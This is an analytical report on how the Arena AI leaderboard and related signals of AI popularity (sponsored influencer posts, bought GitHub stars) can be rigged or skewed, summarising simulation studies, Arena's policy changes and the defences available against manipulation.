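Huang et al., who include Arena's developers, used an offline copy of the leaderboard to estimate what it would take to rig it. They started from 1,670,250 past votes by 477,322 users. Their simulated attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time, always voted for it (or always against it), and abstained from the other battles.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes cast | Battles viewed |
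|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

Lifting the bottom model fifty places took fewer rigged votes than lifting the fifth model to first. The bottom model had only 2,443 honest votes to outweigh, while the fifth had 47,703. The rigged vote counts closely follow the share of battles that contained the target, so they appear to leave out votes cast when another model was mistaken for the target.

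An average model wins half its battles. If riggers vote for it in 4% of its battles, its win rate rises to 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 = 52%, which adds about 14 points to its rating. A leading model gains slightly less because it would have won most of the rigged battles anyway. If it would win 65% of its battles without rigging, the same 4% adds about 11 points.

The number of votes in that 4% depends on how many the model already has. In the November ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 1503, and a gain of 11 points would have put either in third place. Fable 5.2 was new and had 5,216 votes, so 217 extra votes would have made up 4% of its total. Opus 4.6 had 84,188 votes and would have needed about 3,500 more. The percentage was similar in Huang et al.'s results, where the 696 votes that took the second model to first were a little over 3% of its total.

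A new model's rank is the easiest to rig because the model has few votes and Arena shows it more often than older models, so a rigger finds it sooner. Launch is also when journalists and customers are most interested in a model's rank. Arena's rank spread shows that a new model's place is uncertain, but rigged votes narrow the spread just as honest votes do.

### Two votes out of 57,477

When two models are almost level, a handful of votes can decide which comes first. Jenny Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched 57,477 Arena votes for those with the most influence on the ranking. Deleting two votes, 0.0035% of the total, replaced one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with another in first place.

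In both deleted votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets move ratings more than expected results do, because a vote changes a model's rating roughly in proportion to the gap between the actual result and the one the Bradley-Terry formula predicted. A model with a 400-point lead should win 91% of the time, so a loss moves its rating about ten times as far as a win. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested in an interview reported by The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that these voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention.

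On Arena's other leaderboards, the share of votes needed to change first place was 0.09% for questions about images, 0.17% for web design and 0.25% for web search. The problem also occurs outside AI. Deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in a ranking of NBA basketball teams.

MT-bench, a test that uses 80 prepared questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Changing its top-ranked model required deleting 92 of 3,355 judgments, or 2.7%. Jenny Huang and colleagues attribute this to the expert judges and carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, though, which makes a near-tie for first place less likely.

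A rigger can't delete other people's votes, but adding an upset defeat lowers a model's score about as much as removing one raises it. Two well-placed false votes could therefore have decided first place in that data. The rigger would have needed luck to be shown the right pair of models, and would not have known in advance that two votes were enough. The result is better evidence that the two GPT-4 versions were tied than that anyone could reliably rig first place with two votes.

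### How votes on other models move the target

A rigger who votes only in the target model's battles leaves the other 99% of battles unused. Min and colleagues showed that votes in those battles can also raise the target's rank. They used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and chose six targets, whose average rank was about 92nd. They added 20,000 rigged votes under several conditions. The table gives the average number of places gained, with a range where versions of a strategy gave different results.

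| Condition | Rigging only the target's battles | Rigging every battle |
|---|---|---|
| The rigger can see every name | about 4 | about 10 |
| Names unknown in half the battles | 0 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| The target never appears | −3 to 0 | 5 to 6 |
| 100,000 honest votes arrive as well | 2 to 4 | 8 to 10 |

Rigged votes raised the target model five or six places even when it took part in none of the new battles. Min and colleagues write that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a ranking, but gains of about ten places took 20,000 rigged votes, or 1.2% of the total.

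In a more realistic test, the program had to identify the models from their answers. The test covered only 25 models and about 23,000 votes. Rigging every battle raised four target models by an average of about five places when the rigger had the full record of past votes, and by about three when they had only the published scores.

Votes between other models can affect a model's rank, partly because a model rises when those above it fall. The Bradley-Terry model also links all the ratings, so a model's past wins count for more if the opponents it beat gain points.

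Fleisig and colleagues connect this weakness to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks all n candidates. First place earns n points, second place n − 1, and so on, and the candidate with the most points wins. A candidate's total therefore depends on how often, on average, voters prefer it to each other candidate. Fleisig and colleagues cite earlier research that found that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to many people's votes implicitly ranks the candidates in the same way.

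When every pair of models meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks them by total wins. In an invented example, each pair among models A, B and C meets 100 times. B beats A 52 to 48, A beats C 73 to 27, and B beats C 70 to 30.

| Model | Wins from honest votes | After two votes between B and C switch to C | After a copy of C joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 121 | 121 | 194 |
| B | 122 | 120 | 192 |
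| C | 57 | 59 | 107 |

B leads by one win. If two people who prefer B to C vote for C instead, A takes first place, even though A's record has not changed and most voters still prefer B to A.

Adding an exact copy of C also puts A first, even if every vote is honest, because A beats C slightly more often than B does. This works only because A loses to B more often than it wins, so the results don't fit on one scale. If the votes followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, a copy would not change the gaps between the other models. Real votes depart from the formula because one model may be better at programming and another at Hungarian.

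### Choosing questions and adding models

Fleisig and colleagues tested three kinds of manipulation on just over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. In strategic voting, people misreport their preferences to help a target model, including in battles between other models. In strategic prompting, they ask questions in an area where the target does unusually well and then vote honestly. In strategic nomination, someone enters extra models that make the target look better, as the copy of C did for A. The attacker could add up to 10,000 votes or questions, about 10% of the total, and up to ten copies of a model.

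| Manipulation | Largest gain | How common large gains were |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, with the best vote calculated each time | 20 places | 23 models rose more than 10 |
| Voting, with a simple rule | 15 places | 21 models rose more than 10 |
| Prompting | 15 places | Several models reached the top 5 |
| Nomination | 15 places | Most gains were 1 to 7 |
| Nomination and prompting together | 45 places | 9 models rose more than 10 |

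The 45-place jump is the most striking result, but it is not typical. Only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places under the combined attack, compared with 23 under strategic voting alone. The combined attack did not include strategic voting, so the paper does not show what all three methods would achieve together.

Strategic prompting is hard to police because every vote can be sincere. A small model from Meta rose from 38th to 23rd when the researchers added battles in Croatian, and another company's model rose from 33rd to 18th when they added battles in Hungarian. Questions grouped by features such as creativity or mathematics produced gains of up to 14 places, and a site would find such questions much harder to spot than a large number in Croatian.

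These gains are probably too high. The researchers copied existing votes in each language instead of collecting new ones, and they accepted languages with as few as 20 battles. If a model won most of 20 battles by chance, copying the votes would repeat that result, while the model might do worse on new questions. Their own analysis supports this, because models gained most where the chosen language had few battles.

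Nomination requires no false votes, but it does require getting models onto the site. One model rose from 19th to fourth when ten copies of a suitable rival were added. Arena has since made this harder, perhaps by accident. In April 2026 its rules allowed any model generally available to the public, but a later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, limits the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models". That should exclude lightly altered copies of other companies' models, but it does not stop a company from releasing many similar models of its own.

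The choice of models can affect a ranking even if nobody is trying to rig it. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time, some of the remaining models moved by up to four places relative to each other. Removing the Claude family had the largest effect, probably because one Claude model had taken part in more battles than any other model. Removing the same number of battles at random produced some of this movement but not all of it.

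All these gains came from simulations on a fairly small dataset of votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. They could move many models two or three places with less than 2% of the votes. On Arena's text leaderboard, which has 9.2 million votes, 2% is about 185,000. That is far more than the 217 votes in the Claude Fable 5.2 example, because most of the votes in these simulations went to battles without the target and because Claude Fable 5.2 was so new. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the researchers' dataset.

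### What defences do to an attacker's cost

Huang et al. express the cost of an attack as a sum:

cost = (N ÷ m) × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of learning to recognise the target

N is the number of actions (battles viewed or votes cast), and m is the number of actions the site allows per account. With no defences, one account is enough and each action is almost free, so the only significant expense is about $440 for collecting sample answers from the models.

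Attacking the real site would have cost more, because Arena already had Cloudflare bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users. When Huang et al. published their study, Arena was adding a login and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots.

A login makes each account harder to obtain, especially if it requires a phone number or an established social media profile. A rate limit lowers m. If a site allowed 50 battles per account each day, one account would need 900 days to view the 45,000 battles that took the second model to first place in Huang et al.'s simulation. Thirty accounts could do it in a month, so rate limits work well only if accounts are hard to obtain. A login can also change who takes part, since some people will not vote if they have to identify themselves. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older document, describes the planned login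 as optional, and a rigger could ignore an optional login.

CAPTCHAs raise the cost of each action only by the small fee that solving services charge. Huang et al. thought refusing repeated questions might work better. An attacker would then have to learn what each model's answer to every new question looks like, at about $2.20 per question, or $99,000 for 45,000 battles. But that estimate assumes the attacker has to start again with each question. Min and colleagues' program correctly identified 89% of the live site's answers to questions it had not seen, almost as many as for familiar questions, so the true cost would probably be much lower.

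Sites can also look for suspicious voters. Huang et al. propose a statistical test that compares a user's choices with those of ordinary users. It catches riggers who vote randomly when the target model is absent, but not those who follow the public ranking in those battles. To catch riggers who follow the ranking, Huang et al. suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who votes according to them stands out. Larger alterations catch more riggers but make the published ranking less accurate. Min et al. found that the same test detected one of their strategies for rigging every battle, but mixing in some ordinary votes let them avoid most of the detection and keep most of the gain.

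Another option is to discard votes that contradict the existing ratings. In Min and colleagues' strictest version, the site ignored any win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning. Rigging every battle still raised the target model six or seven places. The filter would also distort honest results. If honest voters prefer one model to another 75% of the time, it deletes the other 25% of votes and makes the stronger model appear to win every time.

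Arena has tightened its rules since these studies. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, according to its changelog. In January 2026 it began applying its filters for revealed model names and poor-quality data more consistently, and reported that rankings barely changed. Until early 2026, members of its Discord server could vote on videos that other people had requested. Now only the requester can vote, which makes it harder for a group to coordinate votes on one battle.

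Fleisig and colleagues propose three further defences: verified logins, checks for voters whose choices always help the same model, and limits on viewing many battles without voting. The viewing limit would hinder someone who waits for one model to appear, but not someone who casts false votes in every battle. Many people could also easily get around it by each casting only a few false votes.

To weaken strategic prompting, they suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight. A thousand extra questions in Hungarian would then not increase Hungarian's influence on the ranking. But a group with few votes would count as much as one with many, so each false vote in the small group would do more damage. Weighting each group by its usual share of questions would avoid this.

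They borrow their defence against strategic nomination from the Pacific island of Nauru, which uses a variant of the Borda count in its elections. First place earns one point, second place a half, third place a third, and so on. Research they cite found that strategic voting and nomination work in nearby Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, but seem far less effective in Nauru.

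For AI rankings, Fleisig and colleagues apply a milder version to the wins of each model:

weight of a win = (1 − β) + β ÷ r

The correction weights each win by the winner's rank r in a first count, and β sets the strength of the correction. The preferred setting was β = 0.75, which makes a win by the tenth model count about a third as much as a win by the leader. At this setting, the largest gain from nomination fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The correction also swapped the order of about 3% of all pairs of models when nobody was cheating. Full strength (β = 1) was worse, with an average gain of 4.39 places. The correction is promising for preventing extreme jumps, but it would not have protected the top of Arena, where the gaps between models are narrow.

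None of these measures can stop a rich and patient attacker. Huang et al. acknowledge that someone could hire many people to cast votes that look legitimate. A realistic aim is to make rigging cost more than a higher rank is worth.

### What is known about the live site

The three attack studies were simulations. Huang et al. and Min and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August and September 2024 and kept their false votes out of the live ranking. Fleisig and colleagues also avoided the live ranking, for ethical reasons. The studies make a strong case that enough well-targeted votes would change the ranking if Arena counted them. They can't show how many of those votes Arena would have detected, because its filters are partly secret.

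There is very little evidence that anyone has actually rigged the leaderboard. In a note in Huang et al.'s January 2025 paper, Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate it. The bettor's claim from early 2025 remains unproven. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes it described as arbitrary, which suggests careless voting more than a coordinated campaign. Arena did not give the number of these votes in its changelog entry.

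Arena has not noticed an attack, but that is only weak evidence that none took place, since a competent rigger would try to look like an ordinary voter. Outsiders could search for signs such as a burst of one-sided votes after a launch, but they would need complete records. Under its older policy, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but it now promises only a fraction of the data. Keeping votes private denies riggers some help, as the difference between five places and three in Min and colleagues' realistic test shows, but it prevents independent researchers from checking whether anyone has rigged the ranking.

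## Private testing by model makers and who pays the ranking company

A model maker can rise in Arena's ranking without any false votes. Arena lets makers test unreleased models on its visitors under code names, and a maker that tests many versions can release only the one that scored best. Some companies that use these private tests now also pay Arena for evaluations.

Under Arena's current policy, visitors compare a private model with others in ordinary blind battles until it has at least 1,000 votes or its maker withdraws it. Arena then gives the maker the result and removes the model. The public never learns the scores of versions the maker doesn't release.

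### Choosing the best of many scores

Suppose a maker tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what 1,000 votes would give. About two thirds of the scores will then fall within 10 points of the true value. Some versions will score too high by luck, and the maker will pick one of those. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected size of the mistake is:

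excess of the best score = c(N) × standard error

N is the number of versions, and c(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. c(N) is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. The best of ten equal versions therefore scores about 15 points too high, which is more than the gap between first and third place in Arena's November ranking. Testing fifty versions instead of ten adds only another 7 points.

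In practice, versions usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. The table shows how much of the lead is genuine and how much is due to chance when a maker tests ten versions with the same standard error of 10 points.

| Standard deviation of the true scores | Best score's lead over the average version | Genuine part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 points | 22 | 11 | 11 |
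| 30 points | 49 | 44 | 5 |

Votes cast after a model's release gradually reduce the effect of luck on its score. If luck in 1,000 private votes raised the score by 15 points, 4,000 new votes would reduce that gain to about 3 points. Leaving out the private votes would remove it immediately.

The genuine part of the lead remains, but it can still mislead people. A version may win because its answers are more accurate or because Arena's visitors like its chatty tone, and fresh votes from the same kind of visitor will confirm the lead in either case. To find out why it won, someone would have to check the answers for accuracy or ask people with different tastes.

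### Evidence from early 2025

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how makers used private tests. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. The team began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 public models from 42 makers.

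Arena's published data left out private tests, so the researchers ran a program on the site from January to March 2025 that asked the hidden models to identify themselves and recorded the answers from 5,864 battles. They found 27 private models that named Meta as their maker, all shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. They also found 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic laboratories. A smaller search of Arena's leaderboard for questions about images found another 16 from Meta. These counts are approximate, because a model can name the wrong maker and 14 models remained unidentified.

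The researchers could not see the private scores, so they don't know whether Meta released the version that scored best. They point out that Google took first place twice within eight days in November 2024, with OpenAI briefly ahead in between, which would be difficult without several versions in testing. This is only circumstantial evidence that companies chose which version to release by its private score.

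To measure what a maker could gain, Singh and colleagues entered Cohere's own models. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. If the published margins are 95% intervals, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Chance would produce a gap of at least 38 points only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other.

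The paper's simulated gains are less convincing. It reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The two figures must rest on different assumptions, because testing twenty versions should produce a larger gain than testing ten. If the versions' measured scores follow a bell curve, a 50-point gain from twenty implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a 100-point gain from ten implies about 65. The smaller spread is plausible for versions that differ as much as Cohere's two did, but one pair is weak evidence.

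### Unequal data and silent removals

Private testing also gives makers data. A maker that runs its model on its own servers sees every question Arena's visitors send it and can use those questions to train its next model. Singh and colleagues used battle counts to estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7%.

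Large makers got more data partly because they had more models on the site and partly because Arena showed some of those models more often. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small startup.

The researchers then trained three copies of a small Cohere model, using Arena data for 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors, using an AI judge to compare the answers with those of a small Llama model. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, the two copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one without it.

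Arena objected that no human had judged the ArenaHard answers. The objection is fair, and the win rates do not measure gains on Arena itself. But the experiment still suggests that training on Arena's data can make a model better at Arena's kind of question without making it more knowledgeable.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. They argue that this put open models at a disadvantage, but the difference is modest. About 88% of models with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source models had become inactive, compared with 80% of closed models.

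Retiring a model can distort its rank because visitors' questions change over time. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but was retired early had little chance to benefit. In a simulation with four models, retiring one of them halfway through changed the final order. The simulated models had very uneven abilities, with one beating another 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other. The simulation therefore shows that retirement can change a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much retirement changed Arena's ranking.

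### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, but it had entered a different model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, on Arena. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for people to inspect and said it would add the downloadable version to the site.

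Meta had tuned the experimental model to voters' tastes, so it could have earned its score without luck, and fresh votes might have confirmed that score. The score was misleading because people who downloaded Maverick received a different model from the one voters had judged.

If a maker announces a model's score before the model's full release, Arena now requires the maker to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it is retested. This rule would catch a repeat of the Maverick case, but it does not stop a maker from tuning the model it releases.

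As recently as April 2026, Arena also let the maker of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. A maker could have used those instructions to tell the model to write in the style voters prefer. The policy no longer mentions this option.

### What Arena disputed and what it changed

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected the 100-point figure because the researchers had themselves chosen the spread of scores in their simulation. LMArena estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that new votes would reduce the gain to zero.

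This estimate is fairly close to what the theory predicts. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions should score roughly 14 points too high. Even an 11-point gain would have lifted the tenth model in the November ranking to fourth, and new votes arrive too late to correct it at launch.

LMArena also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping makers find their best model is good. This is reasonable if "better" means better liked by Arena's voters. But the competition may still have been unfair, because a maker with only one version to test can't pick the best of several.

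LMArena replied that any maker could test as many versions as the site had room for. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also denied having an unstated policy, noting that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that makers could test several versions, which suggests that the published rules had not made this clear, so some smaller makers may not have known.

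Another dispute was mostly about which models count as open. LMArena said open models made up 40.9% of the total, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only downloadable weights. Together these come to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

The study made five main recommendations. Arena has clearly adopted only one of them.

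| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Makers receive private results and can withdraw a version |
| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time | Makers can test several, with no stated limit |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
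| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

In September 2025 Arena also began labeling the score of any released model that had a private test as "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes. This label covers more models than the one LMArena had promised in April 2025, which was to mark a score as provisional only if the model's maker had tested more than ten models in parallel. But LMArena had set the threshold at 2,000 fresh votes, and Arena no longer says how many are enough.

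News reports can omit the label, just as they often omit the rank spread. Arena could instead calculate a new model's score only from votes cast after its release. It did something similar in July 2026, without explaining why. According to its changelog, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

### Who pays Arena

Arena is free for visitors and had no commercial product for its first two years. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, which gives model makers and other businesses detailed analysis based on visitors' feedback. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the service's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*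 (2026).

The press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies Arena works with. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* warns that even the appearance of favouritism could damage Arena's business, because model makers pay for private tests while competing on the public ranking. This risk gives Arena a strong reason to keep the ranking fair.

Arena also has a reason to keep its largest customers happy. Sacra reports that Arena's revenue grows with the number of evaluation campaigns, battles and votes that customers buy. Dissatisfied customers can therefore cut their spending quickly, and a strict limit on private versions could now cost Arena money. But this revenue cannot explain why Arena did not set a limit in April 2025, because the paid service did not yet exist.

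Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies to rate those bonds and want high ratings, while investors rely on the ratings to judge risk. An issuer can also switch to a more generous agency. Model makers have less room to do this. The Next Web found that Arena had no direct competitor left after Yupp closed, so there is also no equally large ranking to check Arena's against.

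Arena's staff have less direct control over a score than a rating agency's analysts do, because the score comes from strangers' blind votes. But they decide how often to show each model, which votes to discard, when to retire a model and how to adjust the scores. If a model won half its battles and a filter deleted 5% of its losses but only 2% of its wins, its score would rise by about 5 points.

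### What would show bias

A conflict of interest is a reason to check for bias, but it is not evidence of it. Two of the three companies named in the press release, OpenAI and xAI, had no model in Arena's top ten in November 2026. Customers therefore probably cannot simply buy a top rank, although this does not rule out smaller favours. High ranks for customers would not prove bias either, because companies that can afford evaluations can also afford to train better models.

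A better test would compare Arena's scores with those from an independent panel, such as the one Prolific recruited, before and after a maker became an Arena customer. If customers' scores rose on Arena but not with the panel, and other makers' scores showed no such change, Arena might be biased toward its customers. The customers might also have used what they bought to tune their models to the tastes of Arena's visitors.

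To separate these explanations, researchers would need to examine Arena's own decisions. If Arena showed customers' new models more often than other makers', deleted more of its customers' losses, or repeatedly changed its methods in their favour, bias would be the more likely explanation, because tuning by the makers would not produce those patterns.

Arena says anyone can audit the ranking with its published software and data, but Arena selects which votes to publish, so the public cannot check how it treated the rest. An outside auditor with access to the full voting records and the customer list could run the checks without Arena having to publish either.

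## Paid creators, bought stars and the spread of early popularity

Although AI companies can't pay Arena's visitors to praise the models they test there, they can buy praise on social networks. In a sponsored endorsement, a product's maker or its allies pay someone to publish praise or a demonstration. Startups can also buy stars and upvotes from bulk sellers. These purchases may influence many more people than they first reach, because people tend to copy earlier judgments they can see, a habit known as herding.

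### What AI companies pay creators

In February 2026 the US broadcaster CNBC reported that Google and Microsoft had paid some online creators between $400,000 and $600,000 each to promote their AI tools. According to Shibu's (2026) summary of the story, *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*, these deals last several months and usually cover a series of posts or videos. For shorter campaigns, many AI brands pay up to $100,000 per post. Some creators also get travel, event invitations and early access to tools.

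Plunkett notes in *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* that the highest figures came from one anonymous person who knew about the deals. Creators who spoke under their own names mentioned much smaller sums. Megan Lieu, who posts about business, said that her largest sponsorship was with Anthropic and that her biggest contracts with any client were normally worth around $30,000.

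Some creators refuse to promote AI, including Jack Lepiarz, who has more than 7 million followers. He turned down $20,000 to promote AI image generators and now rejects all AI deals immediately. He objects that AI will make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living, not that the tools work badly. If creators with doubts decline the money, sponsored posts come mainly from people who are enthusiastic or don't mind, and someone counting favourable posts can't tell who declined.

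Companies sometimes closely control the content. Fortune (2025) describes how Brandon Edelman, who has 1.7 million followers on Instagram and TikTok, filmed videos with the team behind Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Most of the videos appeared on Copilot's own TikTok account, which had 176,000 followers, and Microsoft had the final say over what to publish there. Creators who post to their personal accounts may have more freedom, depending on the contract.

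In one video, Edelman asks whether he would still have to pay his credit card bills if he died, and Copilot answers with a definite yes. That answer is too simple, because in the United States the estate normally pays a dead person's debts, and relatives usually owe nothing unless they shared the account. A viewer who doesn't know this sees only a quick, confident answer.

Even an accurate demonstration can make a model look more reliable than it is, because a creator can film several attempts and publish the best one. If a model completes a task on 30% of attempts, then:

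chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

With five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 83%. Viewers see one success and cannot know about the failures. Unpaid creators can also select their best attempts, but a sponsor's money gives paid creators another reason to leave out the bad ones.

None of these reports measures whether sponsored posts change what viewers believe about a model's quality. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to watch either a sponsored demonstration or an unrelated video. Both groups would rate the model's quality, then compare its answers with a rival's in blind votes. If the people who watched the demonstration rated the model higher but did not prefer its answers, the video would have improved the model's reputation without helping viewers judge it.

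### Labels, trips and hidden payments

OpenAI expanded its work with creators during 2026. The analytics firm HypeAuditor counted 61 Instagram posts tagged as coming from a ChatGPT partner in June, 122 in July and 141 in August, according to 24matins' *OpenAI mise sur les influenceurs pour promouvoir ChatGPT* (2026). The counts leave out any sponsored posts without the tag, and better labelling could explain some of the rise. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the aim is to make ChatGPT part of people's everyday lives. Such posts may make a model familiar without showing viewers how it compares with its rivals.

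At the start of August, OpenAI also held its first trip for influencers, at a resort in upstate New York where weekend rooms usually cost more than $2,000 a night. 凤凰网's *OpenAI为网红举办奢华夏令营被批* (2026), relaying a story from Business Insider, reports that guests took classes on OpenAI's newest tools, met a beekeeper and received OpenAI-branded bags and jars of honey. OpenAI described the trip as an educational event connected with ChatGPT Work, a recent product. It did not answer questions about whether it had paid the guests, covered their travel or rooms, or required them to post.

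Сизов (2026) reports in *Блогерів, що взяли участь в PR заході OpenAI, розкритикували їхні підписники* that one guest apparently deleted her video about the trip after the news site TechCrunch contacted her. She kept other videos that did not explicitly mention the trip. Someone who saw only those would not learn that OpenAI had invited her.

The trip also drew a lot of criticism. Coleman (2026), in *OpenAI’s summer camp for influencers backfires*, reports that critics called it tone deaf. Many commenters objected that a company linked to data centres that use a lot of power and water was entertaining people at a nature resort. These complaints were about the environment and the guests' motives, so they provide little evidence of whether the trip changed anyone's opinion of how well ChatGPT works.

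Indirect evidence suggests undisclosed payments on a larger scale on X. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026), Philip Dowdell concludes that more than 80 influencers probably received money to share articles about AI. Dowdell linked at least two dozen AI campaigns to Urban Legend, a marketing company, because the influencers' shortened links passed through a tracking address that only Urban Legend appears to use. Most of the posts did not mention payment. One was labeled an ad and named Build American AI, a political group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

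Parts of this case are well supported. Dowdell found Urban Legend's terms in an archived 2023 copy of its software. Under those terms, creators earn fees for results such as clicks and sign-ups. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the tracked links publicly invited others to become paid influencers through the company. But a tracking link neither proves that a particular post earned money nor identifies the client who ordered the campaign. Urban Legend declined to comment.

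Most of the articles were about AI policy, including whether the chipmaker Nvidia should sell to China. Some attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", which could affect how readers see those companies' models. Even if every suspicion is correct, the campaigns don't show a company secretly paying people to say its model gives better answers.

### Bought stars on GitHub

Startups sometimes buy GitHub stars to impress investors. Sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100. Developers also trade stars with one another, and some projects offer rewards for them. In 2021 the Chinese database project OceanBase offered gifts for stars, and its chief technology officer apologised after a controversy. GitHub's rules prohibit all these practices.

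Hao He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for signs of this trade. The team, led by Carnegie Mellon University, used a program called StarScout to look for accounts that had starred only one project and done almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects at about the same time. A group had to include at least 50 accounts and 10 projects, with each project starred by at least half of the accounts within 30 days. Sellers find it hard to avoid this pattern because they reuse accounts and promise delivery by a certain date.

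StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars, about 1.8% of the total. Some had gone to popular projects that had probably not bought any, since fake accounts may star well-known projects to look normal. The researchers therefore counted a project as having run a campaign only if flagged stars made up more than 10% of its stars overall and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of its new stars. They found 18,617 such projects. In July 2024, the worst month, one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had run a campaign.

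By January 2025, 90% of the suspected projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. StarScout also detected 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign. These checks make the overall pattern credible, but Hao He and colleagues warn that the method can't prove any single project bought stars. It also misses small purchases because of the 50-star threshold.

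AI projects made up 16.6% of the roughly 580 surviving projects that the researchers classified. Their share of all the campaigns is probably much lower, because most of the deleted projects, which the researchers could not examine, had names suggesting pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. AI projects made up a larger share of those that reached GitHub's Trending page, 25 out of 78. Many of the AI projects contained code for academic papers or products from startups, so the study is not evidence that the makers of leading models buy stars.

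The researchers also followed projects from month to month to see whether suspected fake stars attracted real ones. The table shows how many more real stars a project tended to gain later if it had gained 1% more stars of either sort.

| When the later stars arrived | After 1% more real stars | After 1% more suspected fake stars |
|---|---|---|
| Next month | +0.36% | +0.07% |
| Second month | +0.15% | +0.03% |
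| Later months | +0.10% | −0.04% |

By these estimates, a project that doubled its fake stars in one month would gain about 5% more real stars in the next, compared with about 29% more if it had doubled its real stars. The gain from fake stars lasted less than two months and then became a small loss, perhaps because visitors noticed that a project with many stars had little other activity.

The study can't establish that buying stars caused the later loss. Hao He and colleagues point out that inexperienced developers may be more likely both to buy stars and to run projects that lose people's interest. The short-term gain is also uncertain, because StarScout counts any bought stars it misses as real. Part of a seller's delivery could therefore look like new interest from honest users.

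Hugging Face's download counts may be even easier to inflate, because they include downloads by programs. A script could download the same model thousands of times, and so could an honest company's automated tests. StarScout's method would not work on downloads without a record of which account made each one. Likes require an account, so a similar search for groups acting together would be more practical with likes.

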